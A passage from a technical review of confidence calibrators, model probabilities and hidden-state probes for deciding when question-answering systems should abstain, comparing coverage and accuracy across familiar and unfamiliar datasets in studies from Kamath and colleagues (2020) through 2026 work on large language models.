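The variance did far worse than MaxProb. A likely reason is that a probability close to zero has little room to vary. If the model's best guess gets a probability of about 0.03 in all 30 runs, the variance is tiny and the guess looks dependable.

### Why one threshold fails on the mixture

MaxProb was lower on average for outside questions than for SQuAD questions, as it should be, but not by enough. When MaxProb was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on outside questions. The model was underconfident on SQuAD and overconfident on outside questions.

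Part of this gap comes from grading. SQuAD lists one correct answer for each training question but accepts several for each test question, so the model's accuracy is higher than its predicted probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per question, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD, so its accuracy at a score of 0.6 would be near 60%. It was still overconfident on the outside datasets, so the gap is real but smaller than the one between 80% and 45%.

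Suppose that a mixture contains 100 SQuAD questions and 100 outside questions, all with a MaxProb of 0.6. The system would get 80 of the SQuAD questions right and 45 of the outside questions. A target of 80% accuracy allows 20 errors per hundred answers. The SQuAD questions produce exactly 20, but the outside questions produce 55, which is 35 too many. To accept both groups and still meet the target, the system must offset those 35 errors with more accurate answers that have a higher MaxProb. If those answers are 90% accurate, each hundred contains 10 fewer errors than the target allows, so the system needs 350 of them.

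If the system doesn't have 350 such answers, the threshold must rise above 0.6, and the system also declines the 100 SQuAD questions, 80 of which it would have answered correctly. A developer who knew where each question came from could set a low threshold for SQuAD and a high one elsewhere, but users don't label their questions by source.

As Kamath notes, the lack of labels also rules out the usual recalibration methods, which give every answer with a MaxProb of 0.6 the same new score. A calibrator with other inputs can give some of these answers different scores.

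Kamath and colleagues report what share of the answered questions came from each side of the mixture. Combined with total coverage, those shares give the approximate coverage within each domain:

| Score and overall accuracy | SQuAD questions answered | Accuracy on these | Outside questions answered | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, 80% | 59% | 92% | 37% | 58% |
| Calibrator, 80% | 76% | 89% | 36% | 60% |
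| MaxProb, 90% | 29% | 97% | 14% | 71% |
| Calibrator, 90% | 46% | 94% | 13% | 72% |

Nearly all of the calibrator's gain came from SQuAD. At 80% accuracy, it let the system answer 76% of the SQuAD questions instead of 59%, and about three-quarters of the additional answers were right. Coverage of the outside questions hardly changed. MaxProb's overconfidence in the new domains had made the system abstain on more SQuAD questions.

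The table also shows that a system can meet its overall 80% target and still give wrong answers about four times in ten to someone who asks only outside questions. Abstention still helped this user. The model's accuracy on the outside questions it answered was 39% when it answered all of them, 58% when MaxProb selected 37% of them, and 71% when MaxProb selected 14%. When the margins have the shape that Jones and colleagues assume, abstention does harm if accuracy starts below one half, but that did not happen here.

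If this explanation is right, the calibrator's advantage should vanish when the questions are all from SQuAD or all from outside it, because scores can rank answers well even if they are all too high. Kamath and colleagues tested this by varying the share of SQuAD questions from 0% to 100% in both the calibrator's training data and the test. The calibrator and MaxProb had almost the same area under the curve at the two extremes, and the calibrator was well ahead in between. A test using only unfamiliar questions would therefore have revealed almost no weakness in MaxProb.

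### What the calibrator relied on

Kamath and colleagues removed the inputs of the calibrator trained on both kinds of data and retrained it each time.

| Input removed | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| highest probability | 55.5% | 29.3% |
| second to fifth probabilities | 54.3% | 26.7% |
| all five probabilities | 24.6% | 0.1% |
| passage length | 51.7% | 24.2% |
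| answer length | 55.7% | 29.3% |

Most of the calibrator's useful information comes from the model's probabilities. Without any of them the calibrator was almost useless, but removing MaxProb alone made the result only 0.6 points worse, presumably because the other four probabilities provide much the same information. When all four are small, the model may have put nearly all its probability on one answer or spread it over many, and the forest can often use their exact values to distinguish the two cases.

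Passage length was the calibrator's most valuable single input. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as for MaxProb with a retrained model and lower than for the full calibrator trained on SQuAD alone. Kamath and colleagues give two reasons for this. A longer passage contains more spans that could be mistaken for the answer, which should hold in any domain. Length also varies widely between the datasets, so the calibrator can use it to infer where a question probably came from. A passage of 700 tokens is very unlikely to be from SQuAD, where the average is 137.

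The second reason is less reassuring for a developer. Length identifies a dataset only if the datasets differ in length, and some of that difference comes from how people assembled them. TriviaQA's average of 784 tokens is close to the competition's cut-off of 800, which suggests that most of its passages were originally longer. Natural Questions averages 153 tokens, so length hardly separates it from SQuAD, even though the model is barely half as accurate on Natural Questions. In a real application, the unfamiliar documents might be as short as the familiar ones, or the familiar ones might vary in length. Comparing datasets with passages of equal length would show how much each reason contributes, but the experiment did not include such a comparison.

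Passage length may also explain why a calibrator trained only on SQuAD did so well. It could have learned from SQuAD's longer paragraphs that errors are more common on longer passages. This would rarely affect its scores within SQuAD, where most passages are short, but would affect them a great deal on a mixture, where a random forest would treat every web page like the longest SQuAD paragraphs. This is a guess, because the removal tests covered only the calibrator trained on both kinds of data.

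The calibrator's results require some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within each domain, not just to tell the datasets apart. Kamath and colleagues trained the same kind of forest, on the same inputs and data, to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and used that prediction as the confidence score. Coverage was 37.9% at 80% accuracy and 14.3% at 90%, well below MaxProb. Even a flawless detector would have accepted only the SQuAD questions, for 50% coverage at 81% accuracy, compared with the calibrator's 56.1% coverage at 80% accuracy.

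Two inputs that seemed sensible did not help. Adding the length of the question lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 55.9%, and adding the number of words that the question and passage share lowered it further, to 55.5%. At 90% accuracy, coverage rose very slightly. Kamath suggests that such inputs can mean different things in different domains. A long SQuAD question may be easier because it has more words to match with the passage, while a long HotpotQA question may join two conditions that the model cannot handle together. A calibrator that learned from SQuAD that long questions are easier would then misjudge the long questions in HotpotQA.

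### Which outside data helped

The calibrator had a smaller area under the curve than MaxProb in all 20 pairings, but its advantage varied with how similar the known and unknown datasets were. TriviaQA and SearchQA both take their passages from the web, and using either as the known dataset helped when the other was the unknown one. Using NewsQA, the only other dataset without Wikipedia passages, as the known dataset helped with both.

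Retraining the reading model showed a similar link between the two web datasets. Adding 2,000 SearchQA questions to its training raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 48% to 57%, and adding TriviaQA questions raised accuracy on SearchQA from 18% to 25%. Most other combinations of different datasets changed accuracy by less than three points, although accuracy on Natural Questions rose four or five points with every added dataset, and accuracy on SearchQA also rose with each one.

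No dataset helped much with HotpotQA. Its questions are multi-hop, so the reading model must combine facts from two paragraphs. One asks for the name of Queen Victoria's eighth child and youngest son, whom a doctor named John Wickham Legg was recommended to attend. Kamath and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to this multi-hop focus, which none of the other datasets shares. The calibrator's inputs don't measure how many facts an answer depends on, and HotpotQA's 232-token passages aren't unusual in length. Its questions are the longest, at 22 tokens on average, but a calibrator trained without multi-hop questions couldn't learn what that length indicates in HotpotQA.

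A developer choosing known outside data therefore has to predict what users will ask. Data that resemble those questions are worth collecting, but the experiment gives little reason to expect an arbitrary second domain to prepare a calibrator for a kind of difficulty that domain doesn't contain. The advice changes if the developer can get questions from the test domain itself, because retraining the model worked better than using a calibrator in that case.

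### How far the result reaches

Results from one model can prove that a score may order answers acceptably within each domain and still order their mixture badly, but they can't establish how often this happens or how large the loss will be. The 20 pairings all share the same source dataset and the same SQuAD-trained model, and only five datasets serve as the unknown domain, so the pairings are far from independent. Kamath and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.017 for the calibrator's lead over the retrained model in area under the curve. They computed it by resampling, which can't account for untested domains.

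A later experiment with images found the same weakness in MaxProb but had a different result for known outside data. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) used a similar mixture of familiar and outside questions to test systems that answer questions about pictures. The outside questions came from AdVQA, whose writers set out to defeat existing models. With the largest model, MaxProb covered 16.3% of questions at 99% accuracy when every question was familiar, but only 1.3% when a tenth of them came from AdVQA. A trained selector, which has the same role as the calibrator, still covered 25.4% of that mixture.

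Adding known outside data to a selector's training did not improve it. On an even mixture, one selector covered 16.0% of questions at 95% accuracy without such data and 14.9% with it. Dancette and colleagues note that this contradicts the finding for text. The difference may arise because AdVQA uses the same collection of images as the familiar questions, so it has no obvious counterpart to passage length, and because its questions are hard by design. Known outside data also added only 2.4 points in the original experiment, so its benefit is the least certain of the main results.

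Dancette and colleagues also raise the problem of choosing a threshold. In the image experiments, thresholds chosen on familiar questions did not carry over to the mixtures. The coverage figures for BERT-base use the best threshold for each test, and Kamath and colleagues did not measure what accuracy a threshold fixed in advance would give.

Domain shift can also make a system too cautious. BERT-base was less accurate on all five outside datasets than on SQuAD, so the experiment includes no move to easier questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports one such move, from the difficult multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro to the school science questions of ARC Challenge. For the Qwen and Gemma models tested, the threshold fitted on MMLU-Pro was so strict that the system answered no ARC questions. The system also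 answered nothing after a move from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, but this is weak evidence about transfer because thresholds fitted on TriviaQA itself did no better.

BERT-base also had an easier task than a chatbot does. The passage it read always contained the answer, and its confidence scores were little better than a constant guess at identifying questions that a passage doesn't answer. It chose from a complete list of spans in the passage, so its top probability was the probability of an answer. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, which splits the probability among them. It also often has no passage, so a calibrator can't use passage length.

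Recent experiments on larger models keep only parts of the design. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, trained a selector on questions about photographs and financial documents, then applied it to answers from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro on five other visual datasets. They evaluated each dataset separately, so inflated selector scores on one dataset could not displace good answers on another. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) does mix domains, testing the language model Llama-3-8B on trivia questions and school mathematics problems in varying proportions. But the data used to build the rule included both kinds of question, so only the proportions were new.

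## Later experiments on whether a trained calibrator beats the model's own probability

In 2022, Varshney and colleagues seemed to contradict the 2020 study by Kamath and colleagues. They tested confidence scores, including one from a calibrator modelled on Kamath's, on 17 datasets, and none consistently and considerably beat MaxProb. Most of the disagreement comes from a difference in the tests.

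### Seventeen datasets and three tasks

All the answering models were versions of BERT-base. For question answering, Varshney and colleagues trained on SQuAD and tested on the same five outside datasets used in 2020. They also tested duplicate detection, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and natural language inference, where it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

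They compared MaxProb with five alternatives. One averaged the model's probabilities over 30 runs with dropout. Label smoothing trained the model towards softened targets, such as 0.9 instead of 1 for the right label, to curb overconfidence; they did not apply it to question answering. The other three were calibrators, all trained on held-out questions from the source domain only:

- a random forest that predicts whether the answer is right, as in 2020
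- a random forest trained on graded targets, so that a confident mistake gets a target near 0 and a hesitant one a target near 0.5
- a second BERT-base model that reads the whole input text

The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, averaged over the outside datasets for each training set. Lower is better.

| Score | SQuAD (questions) | QQP (duplicates) | MRPC (duplicates) | SNLI (inference) | MNLI (inference) | DNLI (inference) |
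|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.405 | 0.233 | 0.165 | 0.536 |
| Dropout average | 0.444 | 0.236 | 0.382 | 0.238 | 0.162 | 0.537 |
| Label smoothing | – | 0.279 | 0.391 | 0.224 | 0.169 | 0.530 |
| Forest, right or wrong | 0.459 | 0.311 | 0.398 | 0.225 | 0.142 | 0.524 |
| Forest, graded targets | 0.459 | 0.285 | 0.400 | 0.231 | 0.148 | 0.531 |
| Whole-text calibrator | 0.603 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.347 | 0.261 | 0.536 |

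The first forest beat MaxProb in every column, but only by 0.006 to 0.023. Dropout produced the one large gain, on QQP, and lost slightly to MaxProb on two of the inference sets. Varshney and colleagues call the out-of-domain gains "negligible," which is fair for the forests on question answering (0.008) but not for dropout on QQP. On adversarial data, which people construct to fool models, dropout and both forests slightly beat MaxProb on question answering and lost by less than 0.02 on the other two tasks. Varshney and colleagues nonetheless write that every method did worse than MaxProb on this data.

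The inference results show how a calibrator can learn a pattern from the source domain that helps little elsewhere. The model trained on DNLI, a set of sentences from dialogues, was right 94% of the time when it predicted "implies" but only 76% when it predicted "neither." A forest given the predicted label could use this difference, and it cut the area on DNLI from 0.074 to 0.039. On the outside datasets, the same forest improved the area only from 0.536 to 0.524.

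The whole-text calibrator did much worse, more than doubling the area even on SQuAD, from 0.067 to 0.147. Its area of 0.603 on the five outside datasets was about what a random ranking would give. A random ranking has an area equal to the model's error rate, and the SQuAD-trained model of 2020 got about 61% of questions wrong on average across the same datasets. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the texts of correctly and incorrectly answered questions look too similar for a model to separate them. Their calibrator also lacked the answering model's probabilities as explicit inputs, and the 2020 forest calibrator was almost useless without those.

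### Why the two studies mostly agree

Varshney and colleagues scored each outside dataset separately and then averaged the scores. In 2020, the calibrator's advantage had also nearly disappeared when the test contained no SQuAD questions, so a gain of 0.008 on outside questions alone is about what one would expect.

The calibrators' lack of outside training data matters less. Even the 2020 calibrator trained only on SQuAD closed about 12% of the gap in area between MaxProb and a perfect ranking on the mixture. If Varshney and colleagues' model was about as accurate as the 2020 model, their forest closed about 4% of the corresponding gap on outside questions alone.

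Ye and Durrett (2021) provide a better check in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, where they ran both kinds of test on the same datasets. They also proposed a new kind of calibrator input based on LIME, a method that hides different words of the question and passage, reruns the model each time, and estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction. They added up these contributions by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question, and gave the totals to a random forest. The idea is that an answer is less trustworthy if the names in the question contributed little to the prediction. This requires many runs of the model per question, but no access to its internals.

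Their answering model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on SQuAD. The unfamiliar datasets were TriviaQA, HotpotQA and an adversarial version of SQuAD in which each passage ends with an extra sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. The table shows each calibrator's lead over MaxProb, in points of area under the curve of answer quality against coverage, where a higher area is better.

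| Calibrator's outside data | Unfamiliar test data | 2020 inputs, unfamiliar only | 2020 inputs, mixed with SQuAD | Explanation inputs, unfamiliar only | Explanation inputs, mixed with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +4.5 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | +0.3 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| TriviaQA | adversarial SQuAD | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | +5.9 |
| HotpotQA | adversarial SQuAD | −0.3 | +1.1 | −2.1 | +6.7 |
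| adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | −3.4 | +0.8 | −3.8 | +3.0 |
| adversarial SQuAD | HotpotQA | −0.6 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +4.4 |

Both calibrators did worse than MaxProb in four of the six pairings when tested on unfamiliar questions alone, but better in all six when tested on the mixtures. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the calibrators in the mixed test had also trained on SQuAD questions, but the results fit the explanation well.

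The adversarial passages are also nearly the same length as ordinary SQuAD passages, so passage length, the most valuable single input in 2020, can't separate the two. The calibrator gained about a point or less on those mixtures with the 2020 inputs and about six points with the explanation inputs. *CATfOOD* (2023), a follow-up, criticizes the reliance on broad word categories and adds numerical representations of the important words themselves.

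Mixing doesn't explain some of the results on the 17 datasets, such as why dropout helped so much on QQP or why the whole-text calibrator failed even in its own domain. Varshney and colleagues ran no mixed tests, so we don't know whether calibrators have a larger advantage on mixtures in duplicate detection and inference.

### Representations of the question and passage

Text may still be useful as an input, even though the whole-text calibrator failed. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, took the vectors that a SQuAD-trained reading model computes for each word of the question and passage, averaged them into one list of 768 numbers, and gave that list to a set of decision trees. They then paraphrased the passage by translating it into French or German and back, and added the paraphrase's vector as an input. They trained the calibrators on SQuAD and one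 other dataset and tested them on four more. The figures are coverage at 80% accuracy.

| Calibrator's inputs | Trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA | Trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 38.3% | 45.9% |
| 2020 inputs, including dropout | 39.7% | 51.5% |
| text vector | 41.6% | 54.3% |
| text vector and 2020 inputs | 42.7% | 56.5% |
| the same, with paraphrased passage | 43.9% | 57.6% |

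The two columns use different test sets, so only the gains within a column are comparable. Paraphrasing the passage added about one point in each column. Paraphrasing the question instead of the passage slightly lowered coverage.

These are large gains for a test that contains no SQuAD questions. One possible reason is that the test is still a mixture, because it ranks questions from four datasets of different difficulty together. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the vectors for SQuAD and HotpotQA, the two datasets separated almost perfectly, while right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. A calibrator can use such vectors to recognize a kind of question on which the model does badly, even if they carry little information about whether an individual answer is right.

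That would also explain a surprising result from a side experiment. A calibrator given only a general-purpose BERT's vector of the question and passage, with no access to the reading model, correctly classified 62.3% of unfamiliar answers as right or wrong, compared with 56.8% for MaxProb and 61.2% for a calibrator using the 2020 inputs. However, these figures measure decisions at a single cut-off, and a calibrator can do well at that without ranking answers well.

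How much the vectors help depends heavily on the calibrator's training questions. On adversarial SQuAD, the full set of inputs raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 25.4% to 37.3% when the calibrator had trained on adversarial questions, but only from 24.7% to 27.5% when it had trained on ordinary datasets.

### Confidence in the search as well as the answer

Many systems have to find a passage before they can read it. One component, the retriever, searches a large collection, and a reader then takes the answer from what the retriever found. A reader trained mostly on relevant passages can be very confident about an irrelevant one. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, therefore define the confidence of the whole system as

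P(answer | question) = Σ P(passages | question) × P(answer | question, passages)

where the sum runs over the sets of passages that the retriever might return. In the simplest version, they divide each component's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They choose both constants together, according to whether the final answers are right, instead of adjusting each component separately. For a system that generates its answers, this cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 55% to under 4%. Adjusting the answering component alone left it at 47%.

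The adjustments also improved ranking. On Natural Questions, the source domain, the two constants lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.536 to 0.449, and decision trees trained on the components' scores lowered it to 0.391. Neither method used outside data. Dhuliawala and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the test with TriviaQA questions, up to 100%. As the share grew, the area for the unadjusted score got clearly worse, while the adjusted scores stayed fairly steady and the trees did best.

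The unadjusted score was a weak baseline, though. A perfect ranking on Natural Questions would have an area of 0.223, which implies that the system answered about 41% of the questions correctly. A random ranking would then have an area of about 0.59, not much worse than the unadjusted score's 0.536. MaxProb ranked answers far better than that in the SQuAD experiments, so this result is stronger evidence about systems with poor raw confidence than about calibrators in general.

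### Reruns on large language models

Recent studies have repeated parts of this comparison with large language models. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained calibrators for two GPT-4o models from OpenAI and two Gemini 2.5 models from Google. The inputs included the probabilities of the words in the answer, the agreement among ten further answers to the same question, and a model's own judgement of whether the answer is right. When tested on a related dataset, such as a different collection of mathematics problems, the trained calibrator had a higher ROC-AUC than the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. They chose the best single score using the test data, which favours that score, but they also chose the best of several kinds of calibrator.

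The calibrator most similar to the 2020 one used only word probabilities and hardly helped. When tested on the same dataset it had trained on, it beat the best single probability score in only 11 of 20 cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, the best such score had a ROC-AUC of 0.54, barely above chance, and combining several of them did no better. Using all the inputs raised the ROC-AUC to 0.86, because the other inputs held information that the probabilities lacked. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between unrelated domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, and warn that losses there could be much larger.

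*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a calibrator that learns how word probability relates to agreement among repeated answers. When this calibrator was moved from one mathematics dataset to another, it was less well calibrated than the raw probabilities, apparently because the relation differs between datasets. Another learned version remained well calibrated. The study measured calibration, so it does not show how the change of dataset affected the ranking of answers by confidence.

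Whole-text calibrators have done better now that the calibrator can be a capable language model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to read a question and another model's response and predict whether the response was right. They trained it on graded responses from eight models to MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On TriviaQA, which was not in its training data, the calibrator's ROC-AUC was 0.896, almost the same as that of a calibrator trained on TriviaQA (0.895). When a model without calibrator training was asked whether the response was correct, its probability of "yes" had a ROC-AUC of 0.839. This baseline is not MaxProb, so the result doesn't settle the original comparison between calibrators and MaxProb.

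The results probably differ from those of the BERT-based calibrator because Qwen3-8B may be able to answer the question itself. In a separate test on MMLU, showing the calibrator which option the model had chosen raised its accuracy by 7 percentage points over showing it the question alone. Such a calibrator partly checks the answer against its own knowledge, so it should help less on subjects where it lacks that knowledge. The Qwen3-8B calibrator's scores were also poorly calibrated on TriviaQA, with an average error of 0.105, compared with under 0.03 on MMLU. On a mixture, this could cause the same problem as with MaxProb.

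In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) compared trained scores with the probability Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answer. They trained each score on all their datasets except the one they tested it on. Only one trained score had a better average rank than the plain probability, and it combined that probability with information from the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one, it scored 0.77 on MMLU, compared with 0.41 for the plain probability, and 0.64 on science questions, compared with 0.58. It made almost no difference on two other question sets. Two earlier methods that relied on activations ranked last.

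### When a trained calibrator has won

Trained calibrators have done best against MaxProb on mixed tests. They beat it there when the same MaxProb score corresponded to different accuracy in different groups of questions, and when the calibrator had an input, such as passage length or the explanation features, that helped tell those groups apart. Training the calibrator on known outside data then increased the gain, especially when the data resembled the new questions.

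On a single unfamiliar dataset, the calibrators that clearly beat MaxProb had trained on related questions or used information missing from the answer's probability, such as agreement among repeated answers. A random forest that used only probabilities and lengths, and trained only on the source domain, barely improved on MaxProb in question answering. Training on an unrepresentative dataset, such as adversarial SQuAD, made calibrators worse than MaxProb. Developers who expect mostly unfamiliar questions of one kind, and have no similar questions to train on, therefore have little reason to replace MaxProb with a 2020-style calibrator unless MaxProb ranks their model's answers badly.

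## Confidence read from inside large language models and moved to new datasets

A probe is a calibrator that uses a language model's internal activations. On questions like those in its training data, a probe can rank answers much better than the model's own probabilities do. On a new dataset, it may still rank answers well even though the old threshold no longer gives the intended accuracy and the scores no longer match how often answers are right. Many studies measure only one of these three properties, so their results can seem to conflict when they do not.

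### How to build a probe

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Give the language model a large set of questions with known answers and collect its replies.
2. Grade each reply as right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Run each question and reply through the model again and save a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the grade from the hidden state.

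The classifier's score is

*p* = σ(**w** · **z** + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here **z** is the hidden state after standardization, which subtracts each number's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. The vector **w** holds one weight for each number in **z**, and *b* is a constant. The function σ maps the weighted sum plus *b* to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting changes only **w** and *b*, not the language model, whereas Xiao and colleagues' calibrator required training an entire 8-billion-parameter model.

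The formula shows how a probe can rank answers in the same order on a new subject even though its old threshold no longer works. Suppose something common to all questions in the new subject lowers every total by 1. The order of the answers doesn't change, but every score is now too low. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would have accepted an answer with a total of 2, which scores 0.88. The same answer now scores 0.73, and the system declines it.

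A probe can read the model's hidden state before or after the model answers. A probe that reads only the question can stop the system before it generates an answer, but it has no information about that answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two positions in five open models. On factual questions, the average ROC-AUC was 0.70 before the answer and 0.76 after it; in mathematics, it was 0.63 and 0.67. Training a question-only probe to imitate the scores of the after-answer probe raised the before-answer average on factual questions to 0.73.

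In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a score called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which uses only the question. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, and in 2024 Kossen and colleagues trained probes to estimate it without generating those answers. The same year, Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness is concentrated in particular tokens, and that probes transfer poorly between datasets unless the tasks require similar skills.

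### One small model and six unseen datasets

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured how many questions a system could still answer when they applied its probe to new datasets. They fitted the probe to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using about 75,000 graded answers. More than 99% of the training questions came from SQuAD, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The probe has 2,305 parameters and reads the last layer at the last token of the reply, the only position that can draw on the passage, the question and the whole reply.

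On 10,705 held-out questions from the same two datasets, the model answered 81% correctly and the probe's ROC-AUC was 0.88. The model's own token probability, calculated as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, had a ROC-AUC of 0.80. This measure is a rough equivalent of MaxProb for generated text, and it works only if the developer can isolate the answer. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the entire output, including formatting and an explanatory sentence, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.64.

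They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets in the 2019 reading competition. The last two columns of the table describe a system that answers whenever the probe's score is at least 0.5. The shares answered are approximations calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Dataset | Material | Model's accuracy | ROC-AUC, probe | ROC-AUC, token probability | Share answered | Accuracy when answering |
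|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | mostly SQuAD | 81% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 65% | 95% |
| BioASQ | biomedical texts | 73% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 64% | 85% |
| DROP | passages that call for counting or comparing | 50% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 32% | 75% |
| DuoRC | film plots | 60% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 35% | 86% |
| RACE | school English exams | 50% | 0.82 | 0.73 | 31% | 80% |
| RelationExtraction | short factual statements | 82% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 82% | 94% |
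| TextbookQA | science textbooks | 62% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 15% | 89% |

The probe's ranking transferred well. Its ROC-AUC averaged 0.82 over the six datasets, compared with 0.73 for token probability, and was higher on every one. The gap was about as large as on the familiar questions.

All six datasets, however, supply a passage that contains the answer, and Alves and Vermeersch used the same prompt and grading rules as for SQuAD. The result shows transfer to new subjects and styles of reading question, but provides little evidence about questions that a model must answer from memory. On the 164 held-out TruthfulQA questions, which come without a passage, the probe's ROC-AUC was only 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.70). TruthfulQA made up less than 1% of the training data, so a probe trained on more such questions might do better.

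### The threshold transfers less well than the ranking

At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the system's answers to familiar questions were right. At the same threshold, 88% were right on the six new datasets together, so a developer who expected 5% of answers to be wrong would get 12%. Much of this decline would have happened even if the probe had worked as well as it did on familiar questions, because the model itself got fewer questions right. If the probe had still accepted 76% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, the accuracy of the accepted answers would have fallen to about 89%.

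The average doesn't show that the single threshold used for all six datasets erred in opposite directions. On DROP it was too loose, and a quarter of the answers were wrong. On TextbookQA it was very strict, and the system answered only about 15% of the questions and declined nearly four-fifths of those it would have gotten right. The probe ranked answers equally well on TextbookQA and DuoRC, and the model was about equally accurate on both, but the system answered more than twice as large a share of the DuoRC questions. Users would therefore see very different rates of wrong answers and refusals depending on the dataset.

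Alves and Vermeersch also chose new thresholds using graded answers from the six datasets. For each target, they took the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers were accurate enough. Because they chose and tested these thresholds on the same answers, the results are a best case. The table gives coverage on the familiar questions and on the new datasets.

| Score | 90% accuracy, familiar | 90%, new | 95% accuracy, familiar | 95%, new | 97% accuracy, familiar | 97%, new |
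|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.5% | 39.1% | 62.1% | 20.7% | 38.2% | 9.0% |
| Token probability | 71.8% | 1.5% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| Text-only random forest | 73.1% | 0.3% | 22.7% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Text-only XGBoost | 75.2% | 5.5% | 17.8% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Text-only logistic regression | 74.6% | 2.6% | 9.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 57.3% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

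At 95% accuracy, the probe's coverage fell from 62.1% to 20.7%. Part of the drop occurred because the model got fewer of the new questions right, but with 65% of all answers right, a perfect ranking would still have allowed 69% coverage. The probe's scores also separated right from wrong answers less well on the new questions. Alves and Vermeersch's data don't show how much each change contributed.

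The other scores were almost useless at a 95% accuracy target. Token probability covered only 0.3% of the questions, or about 26 of the 8,724, despite a ROC-AUC of 0.73. ROC-AUC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a strict accuracy target depends on how many errors are among the highest scores. A score can rank most right answers above most wrong ones and still place so many errors near the top that no threshold meets the target with useful coverage.

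Choosing a threshold on one part of the familiar datasets and testing it on another left the probe's coverage at 95% accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.9%. Many developers run this kind of test before release, but it would not have revealed the loss on the new datasets.

### Calibrators for models whose activations are closed

Alves and Vermeersch built calibrators that use only text, for models whose hidden states customers cannot read. A separate small model turns the passage, the question and the answer into 768 numbers each, and a classifier uses all 2,304 numbers to predict whether the answer is right. The classifiers they tried were logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

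All three text-only calibrators had a ROC-AUC of 0.80 on the familiar questions and 0.73 on the new ones, the same as token probability. That is much better than Varshney and colleagues' whole-text calibrator, which performed at about chance. Text alone can therefore carry some transferable information about errors, but it wasn't enough to meet a strict accuracy target. At 95% accuracy, the best text-only calibrator covered 22.7% of the familiar questions, and none of the three covered more than 0.4% of the new ones.

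These calibrators' thresholds were also less reliable even on the same dataset. Alves and Vermeersch chose a threshold for logistic regression to give 97% accuracy, but it gave 94.2% on other familiar questions, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

Laya, an open model built to return probabilities for questions with a fixed set of answers, needs no graded answers. When asked whether the answer was correct, it had a lower average ROC-AUC on the new datasets (0.68) than the text-only calibrators, but it covered 10.5% of questions at 90% accuracy, compared with at most 5.5% for the calibrators. At 95% accuracy it covered none. For a closed model, none of these substitutes came close to a probe's performance on the new datasets.

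### Ranking on a different kind of question

Gemma's probe moved between two sets of reading questions, while *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) also changed the kind of question. Ha and Vo used two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and gave a middle-layer hidden state to a random forest instead of a linear classifier. TriviaQA tested memory for facts because they left out its passages, SQuAD tested reading, and Winogrande tested common sense about everyday situations.

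They also tried to make the forest less dependent on the training dataset by adding four inputs that mean roughly the same thing on any dataset: the average and highest negative log probability of the answer's tokens, and the average and highest entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The table gives ROC-AUC without and with these inputs.

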